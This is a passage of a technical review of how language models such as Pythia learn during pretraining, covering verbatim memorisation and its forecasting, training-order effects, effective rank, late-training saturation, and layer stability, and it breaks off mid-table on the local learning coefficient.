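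The decline need not be permanent. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, larger OPT models eventually recovered on the tokens where OPT-1.3B kept getting worse. Pythia's runs end at 300 billion tokens, so if a model's score is still falling at the last checkpoint, we can't tell whether it would have recovered with more training.

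## Evidence from memorised text: what is retained, when, and at which size

A language model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word. Because this hardly affects its average loss, researchers test for memorised text directly, by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest. In the Pythia suite, larger models reproduce more text, and the largest can also reproduce most of what the smaller ones can. Researchers have yet to find a reliable method that uses little compute to predict which passages a large model will memorise beyond those the smaller models do.

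### Counting memorised text

A string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model produces it exactly when given the k tokens that came before it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set k to 32 and had Pythia models continue for another 32 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. They also computed a memorisation score, which gives partial credit:

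score = (1/32) × Σ 1(Sᵢ = Gᵢ)

Here Sᵢ is the true token at position i after the prompt, Gᵢ is the token the model generated there, and 1(…) is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A 32-extractable sequence has a score of 1.

The paper illustrates the score with an invented continuation of ten tokens. After "The patient name is", the training text continues "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States." and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom." Seven of the ten tokens match, counting the full stop, so the score is 0.7. But the model got the first name, the pronoun and the country wrong, and it could have guessed most of the matching words without training on the record. The score also compares tokens position by position, so one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, and the model gets little credit for the rest even if it is otherwise perfect.

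Testing seven checkpoints on all the training text would have taken more than twice as much compute as the original training, so the researchers tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3 per cent of the text.

The count also depends on prompt length. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found that Pythia models reproduced many more passages when given longer prompts, and that the increase was greatest in the larger models. A model that fails the 32-token test may still reproduce the passage from a longer prompt.

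### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

A model can pass the test for different reasons. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories that Prashanth and colleagues proposed in 2025. Recitation means reproducing text that occurs more than five times in the training data, such as a standard licence notice. Recollection means reproducing text that occurs five times or fewer. Reconstruction means completing a template or repeating pattern, such as a numbered list.

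Only the first two clearly involve memory of a particular text. A model that has learned to count can continue "41, 42, 43" correctly whether or not it trained on that list. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that extractability assumes the model would have failed if it had not trained on the passage. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual string but not for a short or predictable one.

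Prashanth and colleagues found that most verbatim memorisation in Pythia is recitation. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues add that many passages a model seems to memorise after a single exposure are templates or common patterns. They also cite experiments with planted sequences, in which verbatim memorisation took substantial repetition.

### Faster memorisation and less forgetting

The main evidence that larger models memorise faster comes from Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and measured the share of training-text tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct. Unlike in the 32-token test, the model was always given the true preceding text, so a wrong prediction did not affect later ones.

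In one set of experiments, models of different sizes trained for many passes on WikiText-103, a corpus of about 103 million tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes to predict 90 per cent of the tokens correctly, even when all sizes had the same learning rate. Size made little difference to how soon models reached 40 per cent. Larger models also memorised more of the text before their predictions on held-out text began to worsen, so overfitting alone cannot explain their faster memorisation.

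No model could predict 90 per cent of the words in an encyclopedia from general knowledge of English alone, so this is good evidence about memory. The team's results on a corpus of 39 billion tokens are harder to interpret. The corpus was too large for repeated passes, so the team measured accuracy on each new batch as training reached it. Larger models reached a given accuracy in fewer updates, but they are also better at predicting text they have never trained on.

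Tirumala's team found that a model with 355 million parameters memorised nouns, proper nouns and numerals sooner than verbs and adjectives. This matters for privacy because much private information consists of names and numbers.

To study forgetting, the team trained a checkpoint once on a set of held-out text and then resumed ordinary training. Accuracy on the held-out text fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The team called the lowest accuracy the forgetting baseline, found that it rose with model size, and concluded that larger models forget less. But the baseline is a raw accuracy, and a larger model would score higher even if it had forgotten the text entirely, so part of the rise probably reflects skill at prediction. Subtracting each model's accuracy on comparable text it had never trained on would give a better estimate of how much it retained.

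### The dispute over training order

If models forget earlier training text, they should remember recent text best. Biderman and colleagues stated this hypothesis in the Pythia paper and then tested it. They reasoned that a model has less time to absorb text into its general representations when it meets that text late in training, so it should be more likely to keep the text verbatim. If they were right, developers could reduce the risk of leaks by putting sensitive text at the start of training.

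To test this, they found the 32-extractable sequences in the finished 12B model and counted how many came from each group of 512 consecutive training sequences. If memorised sequences are scattered at random with the same average rate λ throughout training, the probability of finding k of them in a group follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The observed counts fitted this distribution very closely, with and without deduplication of the training data. The team concluded that training order had little effect on memorisation. Tirumala's team had a similar result in a 125M-parameter model, where the forgetting baseline was almost the same whether they inserted the held-out text after 14, 39 or 63 passes through the training data.

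Lesci's team came to a different conclusion by measuring memorisation as a causal effect: how much better a model predicts a text than it would have if it had never trained on it. Nobody can observe the same training run without that text, so the researchers estimated the missing value with difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. For a batch used at step g, the estimate at a later checkpoint c is

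memorisation = [Y_c(batch) − Y_before(batch)] − [Y_c(held-out) − Y_before(held-out)]

Y is the average log-likelihood that the model gives to a set of texts, and "before" is the last checkpoint before step g. Suppose the values per token are as follows.

| Text | Before training on the batch | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −2.60 | −2.45 | +0.15 |
| Held-out text | −2.70 | −2.58 | +0.12 |

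The model improved by 0.15 on the batch and by 0.12 on text it never trained on. General learning probably accounts for 0.12 of the improvement on the batch, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 0.03. Comparing the two texts only at the later checkpoint would have given an estimate of 0.13, mostly because the batch was easier from the start.

The method relies on two assumptions. First, the model would have improved equally on both sets of text if it had not trained on the batch. Random shuffling of the data makes this plausible. Second, the batch has no effect on the model before step g. An earlier copy of the text would break this assumption, so the researchers used the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data and studied only the first pass through it. They sampled 100 sequences from each stretch of 1,000 steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences.

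They found that the immediate effect of training on a text was strongest early in the run and weakened roughly in line with the learning rate. Much of the effect then faded, and on average it levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the text. Larger models retained more of it, while Pythia-70M retained no detectable effect. At the end of the first pass through the training data, the effect was strongest for the most recent text and too small to detect for many earlier parts of the data.

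Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both patterns. While it is high, each update changes the model a lot, so new text has a strong immediate effect but also overwrites old text. Later updates are smaller, so text from late in training has a weaker immediate effect but survives better. The experiment didn't vary the learning rate schedule, so this remains a hypothesis. The K2-Horizon runs that kept a constant learning rate could help test it, since the order effect should look different in those runs if it is right.

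*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found the order effect, while studying how to tell whether someone's model is secretly a copy of one's own. It ranked training sequences by when the original model had trained on them and by the probability the suspect model assigned them. If the suspect model descends from the original, the two rankings should be slightly correlated. Dividing the suspect model's probabilities by those of an unrelated model improved the test, since some text is easier for any model to predict.

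The correlations were small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they are clear in a large enough sample. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n sequences. With 1,000 sequences the standard error is 0.03, so a correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect. With a million sequences, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero. The training order of the Pythia-6.9B trained on deduplicated data was clearly correlated with that model's own predictions, but had almost no correlation with the predictions of the other Pythia-6.9B, which had trained in a different order. In one OLMo 7B model, the data order of the first pass was still detectable after a further 2.3 trillion tokens of training.

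Lesci's team suggest that the Poisson test missed the effect because of its measure and its statistics. Extractability is a yes-or-no outcome, so it only registers changes large enough to alter whether a passage can be extracted. The Poisson comparison also ignores where in training each group of sequences came from. If the average number of memorised sequences per group rose steadily from 4.75 at the start of training to 5.25 at the end, the variance of the counts would be 5.02 instead of 5, a difference too small to see in a plot of how well they fit a Poisson distribution. But the averages for the first and second halves of training would differ by 0.25, which is about 30 standard errors given the 286,000 groups in Pythia's run. A good Poisson fit is therefore compatible with a real order effect, though probably not a large one.

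The order effect now seems well established for the probability that a model gives to its training text, but there is much less evidence that order affects verbatim reproduction. Lesci and colleagues recommend that developers place text early in training if they don't want the model to memorise it. The Pythia team also recommended this, but for a different reason, which was that developers could then find out before the run ends if the model has memorised the text. Neither team showed that moving a passage to the start would prevent a model from reproducing it verbatim.

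Kuditipudi and colleagues also found strong evidence that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a popular model for studying training, was trained on the original Pile and not the deduplicated copy. If so, anyone who uses its documented data order to work out when it memorised a passage would match the passage to the wrong training step. Repeated text also couldn't explain why the model's advantage on common numbers grew late in training in the Pythia paper's multiplication results.

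### When models are most receptive to new text

Models may also take in new text more readily at some points in training than at others. In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues cite Duan and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models are most "absorbent" 10 to 20 per cent of the way through training. Earlier than that, a model may have learned too little about language to store a passage efficiently. Unused capacity cannot explain the timing, since a model has more of it earlier. The learning rate doesn't explain it either, at least on a schedule like Pythia's, where the rate peaks soon after the start and is already falling by the 10 per cent point.

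The same paper cites other findings that are difficult to fit into a single curve. It also cites Duan and colleagues for the claim that later checkpoints memorise more readily, even when the text is unlike their training data. Liu and colleagues (2024) reported that memorisation scores rise sharply at the end of training, while models gradually lose earlier text unless they train on it again. Differences in learning rate and in how each experiment measured memorisation may partly explain these results.

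### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Before paying for a full training run, a developer with sensitive text in the corpus would like to know which passages the finished model will reproduce. Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast this from smaller, fully trained models and from early checkpoints of the model itself, both of which take less compute to produce. They treated the sequences that the smaller model or early checkpoint had memorised as predictions of what the finished model would memorise.

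Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that were predicted. Recall matters more here because a missed sequence can end up memorised by an expensive finished model, whereas a false alarm might lead a developer to abandon a cheap trial run unnecessarily.

The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study. The others are calculated from these and the usual compute estimate, excluding embedding parameters.

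| Fully trained model | Precision | Recall | Sequences missed, per 1,000 the 12B model memorises | False alarms | Compute, as a share of the 12B run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 803 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 711 | 16 | 0.8% |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 599 | 26 | 2.7% |
| 1B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 488 | 38 | 7% |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 446 | 44 | 11% |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 342 | 66 | 22% |
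| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 205 | 104 | 57% |

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 passages with personal details that the 12B model will be able to reproduce after training. Testing the 70M model would identify 197 of them. If the developer removed those passages and trained the 12B model on the rest of the corpus, it could still reproduce about 800. Testing the 6.9B model would miss about 200, even though training it takes more than half the compute of the full 12B run.

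The high precision means that a larger model usually also memorises what a smaller one does. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Pythia-410M with 2.8B and 2.8B with 12B. In both comparisons, over 90 per cent of the sentences in the highest range of memorisation scores for the smaller model were also in that range for the larger one.

The amount of memorised text also grows with model size. Dividing a model's recall by its precision gives the number of sequences it memorises as a share of the 12B model's total. This share rises from 21 per cent for the 70M model to 55 per cent for the 1B and 90 per cent for the 6.9B. Each doubling of model size adds roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the 12B model's total, with no sign of levelling off. Chen and colleagues found that the number of fully memorised sentences grew less between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters than between 70 million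 and 2.8 billion, which they interpret as evidence of a limit. But steady growth per doubling would also produce this difference, because the first interval is a fourfold increase in size and the second is a fortyfold one.

Using early checkpoints did not solve the forecasting problem either. The researchers tested this on only the first 23 million training sequences, which every tested checkpoint had already been trained on.

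| Sequences trained on | Share of the run | 6.9B: precision | 6.9B: recall | 12B: precision | 12B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.919 | 0.513 | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.913 | 0.587 | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.910 | 0.658 | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.910 | 0.721 | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.915 | 0.816 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
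| 126 million | 86% | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.916 |

A developer who tested the 12B model 16 per cent of the way through its training run would find only half of the sequences that the finished model could recite. To find about 92 per cent of them, the developer would have to wait until 86 per cent of the run was over, when stopping would save little computation.

The first row also shows that a model may train on a passage and only later become able to recite it. By that checkpoint, the 12B model had trained on all 23 million sequences, but it could not yet recite half of those it would eventually reproduce. It may have trained on more copies later, or become better at predicting the parts it had not stored. The falling learning rate may also have helped, since recall rose fastest late in the run.

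These figures suggest that, for a given amount of compute, small finished models predict memorisation better than early checkpoints. The 2.8B model uses 22 per cent of the 12B run's compute and has a recall of 0.658, while the 12B checkpoint at 45 per cent of the run has a recall of 0.641. The comparison is rough because the two tables cover different sets of sequences. It still seems to conflict with *Position*, which cites the study as showing that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller finished models.

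Lesci's team were more optimistic about prediction across sizes, but they were predicting average memorisation, which is easier. Its pattern over training in Pythia-12B resembled that in models as small as 410M. A developer could therefore use a smaller model to estimate how quickly a large one forgets its training text in general, but not whether it will reproduce a particular person's address.

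### Breaking down the loss on memorised sequences

Eichin and colleagues looked for earlier signs of memorisation by examining what each update does to the loss on a passage. The basic idea is that an update lowers the loss on a passage if it moves the parameters in a direction that the passage's own gradient favours. For a single source of change, such as one training sequence, the effect is

change in loss = −(sensitivity × update magnitude × alignment)

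Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the passage responds to changes in the parameters. Update magnitude is how far the source moves the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that movement and the direction that lowers the loss fastest, so it is 1 if the two directions match, 0 if the movement has no effect on the loss, and negative if the movement raises the loss. For example, with a sensitivity of 2 and an update magnitude of 0.1, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.06, and an alignment of −0.05 raises it by 0.01.

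The gradient changes as the parameters move, so the researchers average it along the path between the old and new parameters. The total change in loss is then exactly the sum of the effects of all the training sequences in the batch, of momentum (the part of the update carried over from earlier gradients) and of weight decay (the slight shrinking of all parameters at each step).

The researchers didn't have Pythia's original updates between public checkpoints, so as an approximation they simulated one update at each checkpoint, with the passages they were studying inserted into the batch. They left out momentum because, they said, Pythia's optimizer states are unavailable, but EleutherAI has published them for Pythia-1B, the model the researchers studied most closely.

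For each model, the researchers sampled 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected ones and two control groups of 32. They excluded reconstructions and computer code. The controls occurred about as often in the training data as the memorised sequences, but the final model could not reproduce them. In Pythia-1B, the average loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on their controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for over 80 per cent of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the share for controls.

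The paper's conclusion that much memorisation happens very early seems doubtful for recollected sequences, because the model had probably not trained on most of them yet. If a sequence occurs five times at random points in training, the chance that the model has trained on none of the copies is about 97 per cent at step 1,000 and 70 per cent at step 10,000. Unless the model had trained on near-copies that the duplicate counts missed, the early difference must mostly come from the text itself. Some passages are easier to predict from the start, and a model needs to store less to reproduce them later. Recited sequences can have hundreds of copies or more, so the model could have memorised some of them that early.

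Eichin and colleagues infer from the alignment results that training keeps overwriting recited text, so the model needs repeated copies to retain it, whereas recollected text is stored in a way that other updates do not disturb. For most of training, an update based on a recited sequence had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that sequence, compared with about 0.25 for recollected sequences and 0.18 for controls. But from step 256 onwards, updates based on other training text tended to raise the loss on recited sequences, while their average alignment with recollected sequences stayed near zero.

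Negative alignment may also be partly a result of strong memorisation rather than its cause. Once repetition has pushed the loss on a passage very low, most changes to the model can only raise it. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which supports Tirumala's conclusion that they forget less, and this evidence does not have the same problem with raw accuracy.

The researchers then tested whether these quantities could predict which sequences the final model would memorise. They trained a linear classifier on measurements from one checkpoint at a time.

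| Model and step | Loss only | Loss and decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 10,000 | 77.3% | 88.3% |

With 128 sequences per model, the gains amount to 8 more correct classifications for Pythia-1B and 14 for Pythia-6.9B. This is promising, especially for the larger model, but half of the sample consisted of memorised sequences, which are much rarer in real training data. If only 10 of 1,000 sequences will be memorised and the classifier is 90.6 per cent accurate on both kinds, it would correctly flag about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 93 others. The full decomposition also takes too much computation to run on an entire training set, though the researchers suggest that less demanding approximations might work.

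The forecasting study had published lists of 32-extractable sequences for every Pythia model, but Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the ones they sampled. They attribute this to small numerical differences across different hardware and software, which could change the top choice when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Since one changed token is enough to fail the extractability test, there is good reason to report partial scores as well, and to be careful about small differences in recall between runs on different machines.

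Eichin and colleagues also say that their results contradict Tirumala's finding that larger models memorise faster, but the two studies measured speed on different text. Tirumala's experiments used the same corpus for every model, while Eichin's team took the sequences for each Pythia model from a list of text that model had memorised. A larger model's list includes passages that smaller models never memorise, and these may take longer to learn. Timing every size on the same passages, starting from when each model first trained on them, would be a fairer test.

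## Evidence from statistics of weights and activations

Loss, task scores and memorised text all measure what a model outputs. Researchers can also measure the network itself by reducing a large set of its internal numbers, such as a weight matrix or the vectors it computes for 10,000 passages, to a single number, such as how many directions the vectors spread over. This kind of summary statistic requires no theory of what any part of the network does, so researchers can compute it in the same way for every checkpoint and model size. For the same reason, it cannot show what a model has learned. A statistic that changes when a skill appears may help to predict the skill, but the two changes may also coincide by chance, or both may depend on how the developers set up training.

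### Effective rank

Pythia-1B represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers, but these vectors may vary mostly along a few directions. Effective rank estimates how many directions they really use. To compute one version, RankMe, researchers collect the vectors for many inputs and subtract their average. They then find a set of perpendicular directions and the variance λᵢ along each (the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), and calculate

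pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction i. For vectors with four directions, the result looks like this:

| Variance along each direction | RankMe |
|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3.6 |
| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 |

For weight matrices, researchers usually apply the same formula to the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along each of its directions. Singular values behave like standard deviations, not variances, so the formula gives a different result. For example, variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.2, but the corresponding standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2. Two papers can therefore report different effective ranks for the same matrix.

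### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed RankMe across pretraining in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They used the last layer's vector for the last token of each passage, which is the vector the model uses to predict the next token. The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe fell, rose and then fell again.

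RankMe first fell while the learning rate was still rising, so Li and colleagues call this phase "warmup". The models' outputs were then repetitive and ignored the context. In the "entropy-seeking" phase that followed, RankMe grew by a factor of two to three. In the "compression-seeking" phase, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. The phases came in the same order at every model size and in the intermediate layers, although OLMo 2 7B may have gone through further rises and falls late in training.

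To find out what the models were learning in each phase, the team compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training corpus and predicts whatever followed it there. About 89 per cent of the time, that run was five tokens or fewer. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, agreement with the ∞-gram model grew while RankMe was rising, peaked near the end of that phase and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the compression-seeking phase, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

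Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while RankMe rises and learn to use longer context while it falls. The claim about short phrases fits the n-gram phases that Michaelov's team found. The claim about longer context is less convincing, because TriviaQA questions are short and mainly test recall of facts.

Another of the team's experiments casts doubt on whether concentrating the variance could itself improve a model's answers. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ fell from 83.8 to 22.5 per cent, about chance level. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9 per cent. The directions that most influence RankMe were therefore almost irrelevant to the model's answers.

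The phases may simply result from how gradient descent works. Li and colleagues reproduced them in a small linear model that learned to sort inputs into classes. The model separated the common classes first and the rare ones later. Because it had fewer dimensions than classes, it had to reuse existing directions for the rare classes, and the strongest directions grew fastest. Compression disappeared when the researchers made all the classes equally common or gave the model enough dimensions. Real language models also have some tokens that are far more common than others, and far fewer dimensions than tokens, so they could go through the same phases whatever facts they were learning. Li and colleagues describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

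The training recipe also affects RankMe. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, saw the same rise and fall in a model with 254 million parameters that trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. They also trained versions of it on 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data first. The table gives final results, with average accuracy on 17 of the simple tasks from *What do Language Models Learn and When?*

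| Artificial data | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The model that started with logical derivations had a much lower RankMe than the others late in training. It had the same perplexity as the model that started with brackets but scored 7 points higher, so RankMe reflected a difference that perplexity did not. However, Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once at full length, and they kept only tasks on which at least one model reached 80 per cent.

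RankMe keeps changing after pretraining. Li's team found that the RankMe of Tülu 3.1, an assistant with 8 billion parameters, rose during fine-tuning on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more math competition problems than before when allowed 16 attempts, but fewer when allowed 256. The lower RankMe may reflect a narrower range of answers, though the team did not test whether one causes the other.

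### Why small models can get worse late in training

Small Pythia models can get worse in the last part of pretraining, which researchers call saturation. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, found this in models with up to 410 million parameters by measuring their loss on 50,000 tokens of the Pile. Pythia-160M also got worse at other tests:

| Test | Accuracy at the best checkpoint | Accuracy at the end |
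|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| StoryCloze (the right ending to a story) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| SciQ | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 46.5% | 43.2% |

The falling learning rate should have helped the final checkpoint, so the decline needs another explanation. Godey and colleagues suggest the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the predictions of narrow models that Yang and colleagues described in 2018. A model ends by turning its text so far into a vector h of d numbers. Its output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix) has a row w of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The score of token i is

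sᵢ = h · wᵢ

and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum.

Suppose d is 1 and there are three tokens, A, B and C, whose rows are −1, 0 and 1. If h is positive, C has the highest score, and if h is negative, A does. If h is zero, all three tie. No text can make B the most probable token, and other row values would only change which token has the middle value. If d is 2, the three rows can point in different directions, and each token can have the highest score for some h.

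A real model may be able to give any token the highest probability, but it can't produce every combination of probabilities. Its scores form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. This table is the product of a table with d columns and a table with d rows, so its rank is at most d. Converting the scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every score in a row, which can raise the rank by at most one. Pythia-160M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but a d of 768. If the correct table of log-probabilities has a rank above 769, the model must get some of them wrong, however well the rest of the network works.

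To test how much this matters, Godey's team took trained models of several sizes, kept their internal vectors fixed and trained new output matrices of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. The widths of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 512 and 768, are both below that. The test may overstate the effect of low rank, since a narrow model trained from scratch can adapt its vectors to its output matrix, but it is good evidence that width limits small models.

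However, a model's width stays the same throughout training, so the bottleneck alone cannot explain why performance improves and then declines. Godey and colleagues' evidence on the timing is correlational. In the small models, the singular values of the output matrix became more even for much of training, until one suddenly grew much larger than the rest. At about the same time, the last layer's vectors began to point in similar directions and performance dropped. Pythia-410M does not fit this pattern well. Its loss also rose, although its width is 1,024 and its last-layer vectors did not become aligned in this way.

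A later experiment is evidence that the bottleneck alone is not enough to cause the late rise in loss. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained an OLMo-style model with the same configuration as Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that each layer ran attention and the feed-forward part in sequence rather than in parallel. The new model had the same bottleneck, but its loss did not rise late in training and its effective rank did not collapse. Another version, trained on 8 billion tokens in small batches, had an output matrix with very low effective rank. Its loss did not rise either, though it had less opportunity to do so in such a short training run.

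Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that Pythia's parallel layers are the cause but did not test this directly. Their comparison covers only one very small model size, but it suggests that late decline may be partly specific to Pythia. This is a reason for caution with any claim about model size that depends on the last checkpoints of the smallest Pythia models.

In the same study, the effective rank of the output matrix depended strongly on the training recipe. Across 108 models with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, larger batches and stronger weight decay raised it, whether or not they improved the loss. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40 to 80 per cent of the maximum. Models with a higher rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions, and rank did not reliably predict how well a model learned from fine-tuning.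 Rank was a better predictor of damage from quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The damage was greatest in the models with the lowest ranks, especially at 4 million parameters.

The effective rank of the output matrix also had little relation to the effective rank of the last layer's vectors, which Li's team measured, so a fall in one does not imply a fall in the other. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing these statistics only between models that share a training recipe, and always alongside tests of performance.

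### When layers settle

Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured how early each layer of a model comes to resemble its final state. They ran the same text through successive checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and used CKA to compare each layer's outputs with those at the last checkpoint. After 20 per cent of training, the average similarity in the 2.8B model was about 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with around 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models. Early layers settled first at every size, but the later layers of the small models reached their final state only towards the end of training.

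Part of this difference may come from learning rate rather than size. Pythia-70M's peak learning rate was about six times that of the 2.8B model, so its parameters may have kept moving for longer. The small models' late decline also affects the comparison. If a model changes abruptly near the end of training, all its earlier checkpoints will look unlike the last one, even if its layers had been stable until then. Comparing each model with its best checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

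A model can keep learning after its layers have mostly settled. In the Pythia paper's multiplication test, the 2.8B model's advantage on common numbers roughly doubled after step 39,000, well after its average similarity had reached these levels. CKA is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour may still change.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also asked whether layers with a higher effective rank settle earlier. They divided the effective rank of each weight matrix by its number of input dimensions to compare models of different widths. They then labeled each layer by whether it settled early and whether it had a high rank, and measured how well the two labels matched. A score of 1 means the labels always matched, and 0 means they were unrelated.

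| Model | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 160M | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 410M | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 1.4B | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| 2.8B | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The match is close for attention, but Pythia-70M's perfect score is weak evidence because the model has only six layers. The feed-forward parts of the larger models show almost no relation. The researchers did not test whether raising a layer's effective rank would make it settle sooner, and Kulkarni's results suggest that the training recipe could affect both effective rank and when a layer settles.

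Weights can also keep changing with little net movement. Wang and colleagues compared the direction of each parameter's latest movement with its movement over the next five public Pythia checkpoints. Biases and normalisation parameters, which shift or rescale vectors, tended to keep moving in the same direction more often than the entries of the large weight matrices. In Pythia-70M, the matrix entries at times reversed direction more often than chance would predict. A high learning rate could explain this by making the entries oscillate around a good setting, but the study does not identify the cause.

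### The output matrix early in training

The output matrix also changes near the start of training, and this affects when a skill shows up in behavioural tests. If a vector h changes by Δh between two checkpoints and a token's row w changes by Δw, the change in the token's score is

Δs = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A score can therefore improve because the internal vector changed, the output matrix changed, or both. For example, He and colleagues gave the step-1,000 checkpoint of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". "Is" scored higher than "are", but "are" scored higher when they combined the same internal vector with the final model's output matrix.

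He and colleagues followed the matrix through training by describing each token's row at 32 checkpoints as a combination of shared directions. They then combined six measures of how much these directions changed. The early reorganisation fell in the same window in Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, so size made no visible difference to its timing, but these models also share a learning-rate warm-up that ends inside the window. In Pythia, the six measures agreed more closely than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo 2 7B had a similar peak between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but this could well be due to chance (p = 0.12).

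By step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix already contained a good deal of information about meaning. For all 35 word categories tested, such as animals, a simple classifier could identify members from their rows better than it could from the untrained model's rows. This is further reason to doubt that models learn meanings only when their word vectors settle, which took about 100 billion tokens in Shirin Abkenar and colleagues' study.

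The internal vectors can also hold information that the outputs do not yet reflect. At step 512, a classifier could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's vectors whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verb forms at random. Output matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better with these vectors, so a lagging output matrix does not fully explain the gap. The lag mattered more for general prediction. Replacing Pythia-1B's output matrix at step 256 with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.50, though the same replacement at step 512 lowered it by only 0.15.

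He and colleagues then trained three models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. The directions in the matrix typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, at step 64 with the normal rate, and at step 32 with four times the normal rate. After 270 million tokens, the model with the highest rate had a loss 1.20 lower than the model with the normal rate. By the end of training, at 10 billion tokens, the three losses were within 0.06 of one another.

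This is better causal evidence than most statistics of weights and activations provide. It shows that an early behavioural score can depend on a setting that hardly affects the finished model. But the team trained each version only once. The output matrix also held about 42 per cent of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

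### The local learning coefficient

Some changes to a model's parameters raise its loss quickly, while others hardly affect it. The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom the parameters have to move without raising the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower value means a flatter minimum. For a model with two parameters, a and b:

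| Loss near the minimum | Settings with a loss of at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
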